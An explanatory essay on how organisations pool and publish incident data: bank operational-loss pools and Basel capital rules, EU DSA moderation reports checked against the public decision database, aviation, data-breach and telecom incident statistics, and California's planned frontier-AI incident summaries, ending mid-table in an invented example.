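Comparing banks' losses requires a measure of exposure. The pool uses gross income, which is roughly what a bank earns from interest, fees and trading before running costs. Income is a rough substitute for the number of transactions or customers, but every bank already calculates it. A bank that can't yet report its American losses must also leave out its American income, because otherwise its loss rate would look too low.

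### Why one bank's history is too short

Under the Basel II rules, a bank that used its own model had to estimate annual losses so large that it would expect to exceed them only once in a thousand years. It normally needed at least five years of its own data. Shevchenko (2009) points out in *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* that many loss categories contain few or no very large losses over so short a period.

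Suppose a bank has a loss of more than €100 million once every 20 years on average. The chance that ten years of its records contain no such loss is e^(−0.5), or 61 per cent. A pool of 79 similar banks would expect about 40 of these losses in the same ten years. As with the ten firms and their machines, pooling makes a change in the failure rate easier to detect. Here it also gives the bank examples of losses it has never had.

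These rare events matter because they make up a large share of total losses. Financial IT reports that the ten largest losses in the ORX data for 2021 came to €5.9 billion, or 29 per cent of that year's gross losses. Over six years, the share ranged from 20 to 40 per cent. Most members had none of the ten, so their own records for 2021 would have made the business look safer than it was.

### Modelling a year of losses

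The usual model treats a bank's total loss for the year, *Z*, as a sum of individual losses:

*Z* = *X*₁ + *X*₂ + … + *X*_*N*

Both the number of losses, *N*, and the size of each loss, *X*, are random. Analysts often use a Poisson distribution for the number and a lognormal distribution for the sizes. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the losses follow a bell curve, so most losses are small and a few are very large.

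A computer can then simulate the year by drawing a number of losses, say 93, drawing a size for each, and adding up the sizes. After 100,000 simulated years, the total that only 100 of them exceed is the 99.9th percentile, which determined the capital a bank needed under the old rules.

The model usually assumes that the number of losses is unrelated to their size, and that one loss doesn't make another more likely. Real losses don't fit these assumptions so neatly. Aldasoro and colleagues found that operational losses rose after credit booms, mainly because losses became more frequent, so many banks may have bad years at the same time.

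### How the €20,000 minimum distorts the estimate

Leaving out losses below €20,000 can distort an estimate of losses in the millions. Suppose a bank has 200 losses a year on average, with a median of €20,000. Half are below the threshold, so the bank records only 100. An analyst who fits a lognormal distribution to the recorded losses as if they were complete will get the figures on the right, given enough data.

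| | True value | Estimate that ignores the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Losses per year | 200 | 100 |
| Median loss | €20,000 | €98,600 |
| Spread (standard deviation of the logarithm) | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Single loss exceeded once in 10 years | €14 million | €4 million |
| Single loss exceeded once in 1,000 years | €137 million | €17 million |

Leaving out the small losses makes the typical loss look about five times too large. It also makes losses seem to vary less than they do. Because the size of very rare losses depends mostly on this variation, the analyst underestimates the thousand-year loss by a factor of eight.

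*Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk* (Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly, 2007) calls this the "naive model". The paper tests the model over a broad range of conditions and finds that it underestimates the 99.9th percentile of annual losses in all practical cases, sometimes severely.

The correction is to fit a distribution that starts at the threshold, *L*:

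density of recorded losses = *f*(*x*) ÷ [1 − *F*(*L*)], for *x* ≥ *L*

Here *f* is the density of all losses, recorded or not, and *F*(*L*) is the share of them below the threshold. Dividing the number of recorded losses by 1 − *F*(*L*) gives the true number, in this case 100 ÷ 0.5 = 200.

The correction works only if the missing losses follow the same distribution as the recorded ones, and the recorded losses alone aren't enough to confirm that. Shevchenko advises extreme caution when a large share of losses is missing, as in this example. A high threshold can also make the calculation unstable and its answers unrealistic.

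A simpler method is to fit an ordinary distribution to the amount by which each loss exceeds the threshold. Luo and colleagues found that this usually overestimates the 99.9th percentile, in some cases by about 100 per cent. A regulator might accept overestimates, but when Luo and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in the fitted values, the same method could also produce considerable underestimates.

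Banks could also count the small losses without recording their amounts. *On the Selection of Loss Severity Distributions to Model Operational Risk* (2021) examines how such counts affect the estimated share below the threshold. If the bank in the example knew it had 200 losses in total, it could check directly whether half were missing.

### Whether losses grow with the size of the bank

A bank that uses other banks' losses has to adjust them for size. Aldasoro and colleagues divided members into small, medium and large banks and compared losses with income. The number of losses per unit of income was fairly similar in all three groups. The amounts lost varied much more, particularly at large banks, which accounted for much of the losses from around the 2008 financial crisis. They also cite Shih and colleagues (2000) and Curti and colleagues (2019), who found that larger institutions had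 larger losses.

If the pool contains 40 losses for every €1 billion of income, a bank with an income of €2 billion can expect about 80 a year. The amounts lost are harder to adjust for a bank's size. If a bank with an income of €50 billion pays €5 billion to settle claims that it mis-sold mortgage investments, scaling by income would turn this into a €200 million loss for the smaller bank, which may never have sold such investments. The pool is therefore more useful for estimating how often losses happen than how large they are, although a single bank most needs help estimating the size of rare losses.

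Reported losses vary with a bank's location as well as its size. A BIS paper on loss data collected by the Basel Committee compared how often banks reported losses of €20,000 or more, scaled by several measures of exposure. The typical Japanese bank reported far fewer than banks elsewhere, while typical banks in North America and in Brazil and India reported more. Japanese banks may have better controls or different businesses, or they may record fewer of their losses, and dividing by income can't show which explanation is right.

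### Objections to the pool

Another bank's losses partly reflect controls that a bank using the pooled data doesn't share. Banks can reduce this problem by choosing the losses that seem relevant, which is one reason ORX collects extra details on the largest. They can also use a loss as the starting point for a scenario, where differences in the two banks' incomes matter little. For example, if a trader at another bank hid losses by cancelling and re-entering deals, managers can ask whether their own systems would let someone do the same.

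The pool may also leave out some of the worst cases. In 1995 a rogue trader's losses brought down Barings Bank. A collapsed bank can't update its records, and it may never have been a member of the pool. Shevchenko warns that data on other companies' losses therefore have a survival bias. Press reports can supply some of the missing losses, but only those that became public.

Members might also leave out embarrassing losses. They probably have less reason to do so than an American employer filling in an injury log, because ORX does not inspect or fine them and other members don't see which bank reported a loss. But a bank gains little from reporting its own loss, since it already knows what happened. The pool depends on members wanting good data from one another and doing their share of the work.

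The 2012 rules explicitly allow banks to delay reporting losses from lawsuits. Suppose a bank sets aside €300 million for a case it expects to lose. If it reported this to the pool, the other side's lawyers might obtain the record and learn how much the bank was prepared to pay. The bank can therefore wait to report the loss until it settles the case, unless it has already made the sum public.

Even without this exemption, legal losses appear in the accounts late. Losses from business practices take an average of 827 days, more than two years, to get there. In the ORX data, losses as a share of income peaked in 2009 when dated by discovery, but in 2011 when dated by entry in the accounts. Aldasoro and colleagues had records of events up to early 2019 but ended their analysis at the end of 2017 because the latest quarters were too incomplete.

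Resubmitting the full history each quarter corrects old figures, but losses that depend on unfinished court cases still appear late. A fall in recent losses may mean that banks have improved, or only that the lawsuits haven't finished. Sorting losses by the date they entered the accounts avoids some of this problem, but a high total for one year may then mostly reflect misconduct from several years earlier.

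### What changed under the Basel reforms

Basel II offered banks three ways to calculate the capital they needed for operational losses. The simplest was 15 per cent of average gross income. The most advanced let a bank use its own model if its regulator approved, but the bank had to include relevant data from outside sources. Data from pools like ORX could therefore affect how much capital a bank had to hold.

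This approach's weakness was that different models could give very different answers. Aldasoro and colleagues applied two common methods to the same pooled records to estimate the 99.9th percentile of annual losses for all the banks together. One gave €57 billion, or 5.7 per cent of income, and the other €117 billion, or 11.8 per cent. A bank free to choose its method would have had a reason to prefer the one with the lower estimate.

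The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision announced new rules in December 2017, with effect from January 2023, that removed internal models. The required capital is now

capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier.

The business indicator measures a bank's size from its financial statements. The component is 12 per cent of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15 per cent of the next €29 billion and 18 per cent of anything above that. A bank with an indicator of €35 billion has a component of €5.37 billion. The rising percentages mean that large banks need more capital in proportion to their size, which fits the larger and more variable losses in the ORX data.

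The multiplier adjusts this figure for the bank's own record:

multiplier = ln[e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8]

The loss component is 15 times the bank's average annual losses over ten years. If the bank in the example loses €358 million a year, the two components are equal and the multiplier is 1. If it loses twice as much, the multiplier is 1.24 and the required capital rises by about a quarter, to about €6.7 billion. The calculation no longer uses other banks' losses.

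National regulators can set the multiplier to 1 for every bank, so that past losses do not affect capital. Banks with an indicator above €1 billion must still publish their yearly losses for the past ten years.

Where the multiplier does apply, a bank can lower its capital requirement by recording fewer losses, much as an employer can lower its injury rate by recording fewer injuries. A bank whose records fail the Committee's standards must hold capital as if the multiplier were at least 1. A multiplier of 1 would lower the requirement for the bank whose multiplier is 1.24, rewarding it for poor records. The rule discourages poor record-keeping at such banks only if supervisors use their power to set a higher multiplier.

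### What members still use the pool for

Banks can still use the pool for their own estimates of the capital they need, even though the official formula ignores it. ORX says the pool can also help them compare themselves with other banks, develop scenarios and decide how much risk to accept. Laycock adds that it can inform decisions about buying insurance.

*ORX report rounds up loss events for members* describes ORX's first public report, which covered the association's first five years and included 63,554 events and €21.8 billion of losses at 36 institutions. ORX's *Banking Operational Risk Loss Data Summary Report 2026* (2026) draws on data from 79 banks, and the database behind it holds 1,292,110 events and €674 billion of losses. Because the pool gained members and years of data, its growth is a poor measure of whether banking has become riskier.

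According to the 2026 report, gross losses in 2025 were the lowest in five years, but the severity of technology failures nearly tripled. A bank that looked only at total losses would have missed the increase. A few very expensive failures could have caused it, so members would need to look at the individual events before concluding that bank technology in general had become less reliable.

### Who sees the records and who can demand them

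A regulator can require banks to report losses, but ORX can set conditions only for banks that choose to join. In the EU, larger banks have sent regulators tables of totals by business and event type, and separate details of large losses. The EBA's *Consultation Paper on Revisions to the ITS on supervisory reporting* proposes replacing these reports with a list of individual losses every six months, starting with data up to the end of 2027. The consultation closed in July 2026.

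The EBA's main reason for preferring individual loss records is that its new classification has 26 detailed categories and 15 additional attributes, so tables of totals would become very large. Banks already keep a list of their losses, and the EBA expects sending that list to be simpler than producing the tables. The FDA reasoned the opposite way when it replaced individual device reports with summaries to save its reviewers' time. Once companies keep records in a standard form and regulators can sort them by computer, a summary may save less work than it used to.

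| | Members' pool (ORX) | Regulator's database (EBA proposal) |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Banks that join | Banks above a legal size threshold; others may volunteer |
| Who can compel reports | No public authority | Regulators |
| Who can read individual losses | All members, without the bank's name | Regulators, with the bank's name |

The regulator can also require banks to count some losses sooner. Under the Basel rules, a bank must count a legal loss no later than the date it sets money aside, while the 2012 ORX rules let it wait for a settlement. The regulator also knows which bank had each loss, so it can see whether five similar frauds happened at five banks or all at one. ORX members can't see this, and neither could Aldasoro and colleagues.

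But a bank can't learn from a regulator's database unless the regulator shares its contents. The Star's *Cyber risk remains a top concern for financial institutions in 2026* (2026) reports that Malaysia's central bank put operational losses at 0.11 per cent of the banking system's capital in the second half of 2025, up from 0.04 per cent in the first half. The central bank attributed the losses mainly to a few isolated frauds and system disruptions. This explanation may reassure the public, but other banks would need to know how the frauds worked to prevent similar ones.

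A members' pool can also collect near misses, which a loss database would not contain. ORIC International, a similar association for insurers and asset managers, shares both near misses and losses, according to its chief executive, Coombe, in *It's all about data*. If an employee notices a mistaken €50 million payment minutes before it leaves the bank, the loss is zero and the event would fall below the €20,000 threshold, but other firms could still learn how the payment got so far.

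## Checking platform summaries against individual decisions

Only members of ORX can check a total against the individual losses behind it, and the FDA kept its old device spreadsheets private. The EU lets anyone make this kind of check on online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law, platforms must publish regular totals of their content moderation decisions, such as removing posts and suspending accounts. They must also send a record of each decision to a public database. If a platform reports a million removals and the database holds 700,000, anyone can notice the gap and ask about it.

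### Early reports and a German fine

Large platforms first published moderation figures voluntarily, and each chose what to count. If one platform listed threats under harassment and another under violence, a reader couldn't add up the threats or tell which platform had acted on more of them. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) cites 2023 research by Urman and Makhortykh, who found that platforms' reports still differed greatly in scope and detail and often explained little about their methods.

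Germany's Network Enforcement Act of 2017 required social networks that received more than 100 complaints a year about unlawful content to publish a report every six months on how they handled those complaints, according to Taylor Wessing's *Enforcing the German Network Enforcement Act*.

In July 2019 Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million over its report for the first half of 2018, its first under a new hate speech law. Facebook had two channels for complaints but counted only those from the channel dedicated to the law, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Facebook hit with fine for under-reporting illegal content complaints in Germany* (2019). *Germany fines Facebook $2.3 million under hate speech law* (2019) adds that the report's information about language skills was incomplete. The Associated Press (2019) reported that Facebook disputed the finding about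 complaints, said the law was unclear and planned to appeal.

The fine was substantial by the law's standards, since the maximum for such failures was €5 million, according to Clifford Chance's *Facebook issued with 2 million euro fine* (2019). But readers could not have known from Facebook's total that a whole channel was missing. To find that out from the data, an outsider would have needed a list of individual complaints, which the law did not require Facebook to publish.

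### What platforms report and record

Under the DSA, most online services report once a year. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU are considered "very large" and report every six months. Small firms are exempt unless their platform is very large. In December 2025, there were 22 very large platforms and two very large search engines, according to a document published by the Council of the EU.

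At first, reporting periods depended on when the EU had designated each platform as very large, and the reports used different formats and categories. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced fixed periods and a common template. Reports are due within two months of the end of each period. The largest platforms first used the template for July to December 2025, in reports due by the end of February 2026. For most other services, the first full year under the new rules is 2026, and those reports are due by the end of February 2027.

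| Subject | What the platform must report |
|---|---|
| Orders from national authorities | Number of orders, items they name, median response time |
| Notices of illegal content | Number of notices, items they name, actions taken, median time to act |
| Measures on the platform's own initiative | Number by reason and by type of restriction |
| Appeals | Number, decisions upheld or reversed, median time |
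| Automated moderation | Measures taken solely by machine or without one, and how often the machine is right |
| Moderators (very large platforms only) | Staff and contractors, and how many understand each official EU language |
| Users (very large platforms and search engines only) | Monthly average in each country |

A platform must enter zero if something could have happened but did not, and leave the cell blank if it could not have happened. For example, a platform that received no orders from Malta enters zero, while one that never pays its users leaves the number of suspended payments blank. As with the sections of a drug maker's report, the reader can then tell whether the count was zero or the category did not apply.

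Platforms may correct a published report if they mark and explain the changes, and every version must stay public for at least five years. Snap, which runs Snapchat, published its report for the second half of 2025 on 27 February and a second version on 1 April, according to its *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026). A researcher therefore has to state which version they used in a comparison.

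The decision database opened in September 2023 for very large platforms, and most others had to join in February 2024. Each record, called a statement of reasons, has its own identification number. The record gives the category of violation, the action taken, and whether a machine detected the content or made the decision, according to EPIC's *European Commission Publishes Interactive Summary of Platform Content Moderation Data* (2024). Other fields cover the type of content, whether the platform acted on a notice, and the dates of the content and the decision. Platforms must send records "without undue delay".

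A record does not contain the post or identify its author. A researcher can see that a platform removed a video for hate speech, but can't watch the video to judge whether the platform was right.

### How accurate the machines are

The template includes three measures of automated moderation. Accuracy is the share of all items the system classifies correctly. Precision is the share of items it acts on that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking items it catches.

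According to Trujillo and colleagues, YouTube reported 98.92 per cent accuracy, 86.35 per cent precision and 0.15 per cent recall for user content in the second half of 2025. If all three figures described the same million items, about 10,800 of them would break the rules, and the system would catch about 16 of those and wrongly act on two or three other items. A system that never acted on anything would be about as accurate, because nearly 99 per cent of the items would follow the rules. YouTube reported 99.96 per cent recall for advertisements, so it may have measured recall differently for the two kinds of content.

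Very large platforms must also break these figures down by language, because a system that works well in English may work badly in Maltese. Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24 official EU languages and X for seven. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead, and Pinterest gave neither. The paper contradicts itself about LinkedIn. Snapchat explained that it does not generally track the language of its content, which is a fair reason for omitting the figures, but Maltese users still don't have them.

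### What researchers found when they compared the two

Researchers began comparing reports with records soon after the database opened. In *The DSA Transparency Database*, Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023) analysed all 353 million records that the eight largest social media platforms sent in its first 100 days. They found that a remarkable share of the data was inconsistent and that X's data had the most problems. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but marked no database records as fully automated.

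Part of the problem was the design of the database. *Automated Transparency* (2024), which examined 131 million records from November 2023, concluded that the database's structure left platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclosed. The Commission has since changed the categories to match those in the reports. In *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026), it said the change would allow consistency checks "at scale".

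Trujillo and colleagues checked the same eight platforms' first reports in the new format against the 630 million records the platforms sent from July to December 2025. The table compares measures that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules. These measures make up most of the records.

| Platform | Database (millions) | Report (millions) | Report ÷ database |
|---|---|---|---|
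| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 | 0.93 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 | 0.99 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 | 1.05 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 | 1.09 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 | 1.5 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 | 27 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 | 29 |
| YouTube, user content | 0.17 | 29.95 | About 180 |
| X | None | 20.87 | – |

Altogether the platforms reported about 794 million of these measures, 27 per cent more than the 625 million in the database. The overall difference is a poor guide to the gaps at LinkedIn, Snapchat and YouTube, because those platforms contribute few records to the total.

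The figures for notices of illegal content differed too, sometimes in the opposite direction. Snapchat reported 2,961 actions after ordinary notices, but the database held 1,755,538. LinkedIn reported 484, and the database held 24,570. YouTube reported 84 actions after notices from "trusted flaggers" (expert organisations that national regulators have approved), but the database held one.

A platform's report and its database records can have similar totals but differ in other ways. YouTube's two counts for advertisements differ by less than 2 per cent, but YouTube attributed a far larger share of the measures to automation in its report than in its database records.

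The shared categories don't yet make platforms fully comparable either. LinkedIn and Pinterest say that when content breaks both the law and their own rules, they file it under their own rules. A reader who compared only the counts of illegal content could conclude that these platforms rarely find any. Snapchat also files its own-initiative measures under its own rules, but it marked 28.9 per cent of the database records as also involving illegal content.

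### Innocent reasons for a mismatch

The report and the database may count different things. Under the template, a notice that lists ten videos counts as one notice and ten items, and if two people report the same video, that counts as two notices. A platform that suspends an account might count one suspension, or might also count every post that disappears with it.

Two teams at the same company could also easily label the removal of a user-reported post differently. The regulation treats a measure as the platform's own initiative unless an authority's order or a notice under the DSA came first. A user who presses an ordinary "report" button because a post breaks the platform's rules may not have submitted such a notice.

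This might explain why Snapchat's database records contain so many notices and its report so few. But it can't explain the main gap, because Snapchat sent only 2.45 million records of all kinds and reported 19.79 million own-initiative measures. It can't explain LinkedIn's gap either, because LinkedIn sent about 180,000 records and reported about 4 million measures.

Delays may also help explain why the database held 35 per cent fewer measures than TikTok reported, but they probably account for only a small part of the difference. Half of TikTok's records arrived more than 17.6 days after the decision, so many December decisions would have reached the database in January. But 17.6 days is only about a tenth of the half-year, and some late records from June would have arrived in July, offsetting some of the loss.

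X's individual records differ from its reports mainly in scope. Since the database opened, X has sent records only for illegal content, leaving out everything it removes under its own rules. The records it does send are hard to believe. X labeled the content "synthetic media" in almost all of its roughly 220,000 records, and in practically all of them it reported acting without automation on the day the content appeared. Trujillo and colleagues found X's reports much better and suspect that separate teams produce the reports and the records.

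Comparing a platform's summaries with its records of individual decisions can show that two numbers disagree, but it can't show which is right or reveal a decision missing from both. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* proposes comparing both sources with the platform's internal data as well. This would be a much stronger test, but outsiders can't do it without the company's help.

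### Working through an invented mismatch

Suppose a video platform reports taking 120,000 measures on its own initiative from July to December, but a researcher finds only 90,000 matching records that reached the database in those months. The researcher and the platform try to reconcile the two counts.

| Step | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Matching records that arrived from July to December | | 90,000 |
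| Add December decisions that arrived in January | +4,000 | 94,000 |
| Remove June decisions that arrived in July | −1,000 | 93,000 |
| Count the videos hidden when accounts were suspended | +15,000 | 108,000 |
| Add decisions that the database labels as responses to notices | +5,000 | 113,000 |
| Total in the platform's report | | 120,000 |
| Still unexplained | | 7,000 |

The researcher can correct for late records without help, using the dates in the database. The next two steps need the platform's help. The platform explains that when it suspends an account, it sends the database one record for the account, but in its report it also counts each video hidden by the suspension. It also finds 5,000 removals that it classified as own-initiative in its report but as responses to notices in the database.

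The remaining 7,000 are 6 per cent of the reported total. The researcher compares the two sources category by category to find them and sees that nearly all the missing measures concern scams. The daily database files contain no scam records from 3 to 5 October. The platform checks its systems, discovers that a software fault stopped it from sending records on those days, and now has to send the missing records.

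Only the missing scam records are a clear failure to send data, and they make up less than a quarter of the original gap of 30,000. A regulator could not have learned this from the gap alone. If the platform had also sent 7,000 other records twice, the adjusted totals would have matched exactly and the researcher might have stopped there. Totals by category, type of restriction and degree of automation are therefore worth comparing even when the overall numbers agree.

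### More removals may mean less abuse

Even perfectly reconciled figures count what platforms do, not how much harm people suffer. If we ignore mistaken removals,

removals = rule-breaking posts × share that the platform removes.

Suppose users publish a million rule-breaking posts in one half-year and the platform removes 40 per cent of them, or 400,000. In the next half-year they publish 800,000 and the platform removes 60 per cent, or 480,000. Removals have risen by a fifth even though users published fewer rule-breaking posts. Removals would also have risen if the platform had banned more kinds of content.

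Pinterest shows how hard a real increase can be to interpret. It sent about 2 records per monthly user in the second half of 2025, up from about 0.5 in its early data, an increase that Trujillo and colleagues find odd. Some of the increase may come from the length of the periods, since their first study covered 100 days and the second 184, but the daily rate still roughly doubled. The rate alone doesn't show whether Pinterest had more prohibited content, enforced its rules more strictly or changed how it counts.

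Dividing by the number of users adjusts for exposure, as dividing injuries by hours worked does, but platforms struggle to count their users. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has about 18 million residents. Even if every resident, Dutch business and foreign tourist used YouTube, it would have fewer than 29 million users there. Google said it may have overcounted because it is difficult to recognise one person on several devices, although its figures covered signed-in users.

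Under the template, platforms must report a measure of exposure to illegal or prohibited content, such as its share of all views. Where applicable, they must also estimate how many people see such content before the platform acts. These figures come closer to measuring harm than removal counts do, because a post removed after ten views and one removed after ten million each count as one removal.

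However, the platform still decides which content breaks its rules, so its estimate can miss the same posts that its moderators miss. The platform also enters its answer in a free-text field of up to 5,000 characters, so researchers can't collect it as easily as the removal counts.

Appeals give some idea of the harm moderation does when a platform punishes someone who broke no rule. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission reported on implementation of user speech rights* (2026) summarises Commission figures for the DSA's first two years, when users submitted 165 million appeals through platforms' own systems and 30 per cent led to a reversal. This rate can't be generalised to all moderation decisions, since people probably appeal more often when they have a good case. Many people with a good case also never appeal, so the roughly 50 million reversals don't include every mistake.

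### Enforcing the duty to report

According to Trujillo and colleagues, several of the Commission's formal proceedings against major platforms involve alleged transparency failures. The Council of the EU document, which covers the period up to early 2026, focuses more on enforcement concerning illegal content, elections and the protection of children. These issues are more urgent than reporting errors, but the Commission needs reliable figures to judge whether platforms are dealing with them.

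Trujillo and colleagues recommend that software check every report before publication. This seems an easy improvement, and it could have caught TikTok's wrong codes for seven languages or X's claim to have more English-speaking moderators than moderators in total. For less obvious problems, such as what counts as "solely" automated moderation, they want the Commission to define terms more clearly, because a fine would be hard to justify if two reasonable readings of the rule give different numbers.

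The DSA requires platforms to record restrictions on content that breaks their own rules, as well as restrictions on illegal content. In its own report, X counted 20.87 million measures against content that broke its rules, but the database has no record of any of them. The Commission doesn't need a new definition to deal with these missing records.

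## Publishing anonymised statistics from confidential reports

Outsiders can check a platform's totals against the EU's moderation database because the individual records are public. Most incident reports, however, are confidential, so the public sees only the statistics that an authority compiles from them. From 2027, California must compile such statistics about frontier AI. Authorities in aviation, data protection and telecoms have done so for years.

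### Classifying and merging the reports

NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report unsafe situations to it, including their own mistakes. They sent 106,087 reports in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts read each report within five working days and decide how urgent it is. If a report describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, they can alert an organisation that can fix it.

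The analysts combine reports of the same event into one record, so a near-collision counts once even if both crews and a controller report it. They may phone a reporter for clarification before removing the person's name and other identifying details. NASA then destroys the original report, which prevents later demands for the reporter's name but also means that nobody can check the analysts' work against the original.

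Fewer than 20 per cent of reports enter the public database, according to the *Business Rules* page of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and funds the system. The FAA also notes that the database left out aircraft make and model until 1995. Before then, a researcher could not have used it to find a recurring fault in one model.

In Australia, businesses and federal agencies must notify the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) of any data breach likely to cause serious harm. A breach that affects several organisations can produce several notifications. The OAIC's *Notifiable data breaches report January to June 2024* (2024) uses data as of 31 July, a month after the period ended, and notes that later reports might revise the figures.

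### Deciding which incidents enter the total

European telecom operators report serious failures to their national regulators, which pass the worst ones on to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) counted 188 incidents in 2024, the most ENISA had ever received and up from 156 the year before. Romania's regulator, ANCOM, counted 861 in Romania alone. The totals can differ this much because ENISA receives only incidents above an agreed threshold. Most countries have lowered their national reporting thresholds in recent years, so ENISA's record total doesn't show that networks fail more often.

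The official count also misses other kinds of incident, because national regulators had agreed to concentrate on outages, which spies who break into networks usually try to avoid causing. Boutemeur (2025), in *2024 Telecommunications Cyber Threat Overview*, found 30 telecom cybersecurity incidents in open sources for the same year. Only 15 of the 188 incidents in ENISA's count were malicious acts, and nearly half of those involved cut cables.

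In October 2024 the EU's NIS2 directive replaced the telecom reporting rules with common rules for many sectors. An organisation sends an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and another report within a month, as an ENISA chart shows. Every three months each country sends ENISA a summary with anonymised and aggregated data on incidents, threats and near misses, according to the directive's text in Hannes Snellman's *Cybersecurity risk-management measures and reporting obligations*. ENISA reports its findings every six months.

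ENISA's *Incident Reporting with CIRAS v2 Manual* tells national officials to prepare the summary by entering incidents one at a time, or uploading a spreadsheet with a row for each, and then selecting which to include in that quarter's report. In the manual's example, the official selects three of four incidents. The manual gives no criteria for leaving one out, so a short summary may mean that a country had few incidents or that its official selected only some of them.

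CERT.at's *Incident Reporting* (2026), a blog post by Otmar Lendl of Austria's computer emergency response team, criticises the statistics that ENISA publishes from these reports. System failures had been the main cause of incidents for years, but malicious actions overtook them in 2025, and ENISA did not explain why. Lendl had noticed that voluntary reports in Austria were much more likely than mandatory ones to involve malicious actions.

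A change in the mix of reports could therefore produce the whole effect. Suppose a country has 100 mandatory reports, of which 20 concern attacks. The next year those numbers are unchanged, but ENISA also receives 200 voluntary reports, of which 140 concern attacks. The share of reports that concern attacks rises from 20 to 53 per cent, even if organisations suffered the same number of attacks in both years.

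Lendl concludes that the figures are not fit for decision making. That conclusion is fair for trends and comparisons between countries, but the totals may still be good enough to show that a problem such as cable cuts is common.

### Grouping and explaining the figures

ENISA measures the severity of telecom failures in user hours, the number of users affected multiplied by the hours of disruption. Although the number of incidents rose in 2024, user hours lost fell by 55 per cent. Naydenov and colleagues suggest that better outage management and more resilient networks may explain the fall, but the breakdown by cause makes this explanation less convincing.

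| Cause | Million user hours lost, 2023 | Million user hours lost, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 3,439 | 548 |
| Human errors | 181 | 402 |
| Natural phenomena | 72 | 605 |
| Malicious actions | 214 | 184 |

The whole fall came from system failures, while losses from the other three causes together more than doubled. If networks had become more resilient in general, losses from storms and mistakes would probably have fallen too. A few huge system failures in 2023 could have produced the same pattern.

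Finer categories can also mislead because one incident may have several causes. A storm that floods an exchange and cuts a cable, for example, counts under each cause. For natural phenomena, Naydenov and colleagues attribute 318 million user hours to floods, 277 million to heavy wind, 243 million to external environmental causes and 216 million to cable cuts. These add up to 1,054 million, although natural phenomena caused only 605 million in total.

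Outsiders can also find errors in detailed figures. The 2024 report gives the number of failures by third parties in 2023 as 52 in one place and 38 in another, so the increase to 65 in 2024 is either 25 or 71 per cent. Its breakdown by type of incident adds up to 187 instead of 188. Readers can't resolve these discrepancies without the individual reports.

Authorities also interpret similar changes in opposite ways. Australian data-breach notifications rose by 8 per cent to a record 1,205 in 2025, and the privacy commissioner called the threat "substantial and rising year on year" in OAIC's *Data breach notifications increase to all time high in 2025*. When aviation reports surged in 2023, NASA called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. Either interpretation could be right,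 since the level of under-reporting may also have changed.

The reporting interval also matters. OAIC received 532 notifications in the first half of 2025, 10 per cent fewer than in the previous six months. The yearly total, a record, implies about 673 in the second half, so the apparent improvement at mid-year did not last.

The FAA advises that confidential aviation reports "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". Some groups report more readily than others, and nobody knows how many similar events go unreported. Report counts also depend on the number of flights. NASA (2021) recorded 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39 per cent, because the pandemic had grounded much of the fleet. The FAA recommends using the reports to identify hazards for further study.

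### What California must produce

SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to produce a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about critical safety incidents. The Attorney General must do the same for reports from employees who work on the risk of such incidents and believe that their company has broken the law or poses a serious danger to the public. Both duties begin on 1 January 2027, but the law sets no deadline for the first reports, so they may appear later.

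Both yearly summaries go to the California Legislature and the Governor. The Legislature exempted the original incident and employee reports from the public-records law but not the summaries, so the public should be able to read them. Both offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The Attorney General must also protect the employees' confidentiality, which could be difficult if only a few people at a company work on a particular risk.

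The emergency office will count incidents by the date it reviewed them, so an incident that a developer reports in December and the office reviews in February could appear in the following year's summary. The office must review every report from a developer but may choose which reports from the public to review, so the total will also depend on how much time its staff have.

Some incidents may never reach the office. If the office decides that a federal reporting rule is at least as strict as California's, developers can follow the federal rule instead, even if it doesn't require them to tell the state. California's count could then fall simply because companies had started reporting to the federal government.

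The two summaries will cover different sets of events. Under the rules for developers, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) is a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. The rules for employees also cover thefts that damage property. An employee could therefore correctly warn the Attorney General about a theft that the company did not have to report to the emergency office.

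### Four incidents at six companies

Suppose six companies are subject to the law, and in 2027 the emergency office receives eight filings. The companies send four incident reports and an amended version of one of them. Members of the public send three reports, two about an injury already in the news and one about a chatbot's bad legal advice. The office rejects the report about legal advice because it does not qualify, and merges the other seven filings into four incidents.

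Statisticians call each number in a table a cell. To protect confidentiality, they often hide cells with values below a minimum, such as three or five. The table shows what the office could publish under different rules.

| Kind of incident | True number | Hide 1 and 2 | Hide 0 to 2 | Hide 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals or alters weights, causing injury | 1 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
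| A catastrophic risk causes harm | 0 | 0 | Hidden | Hidden |
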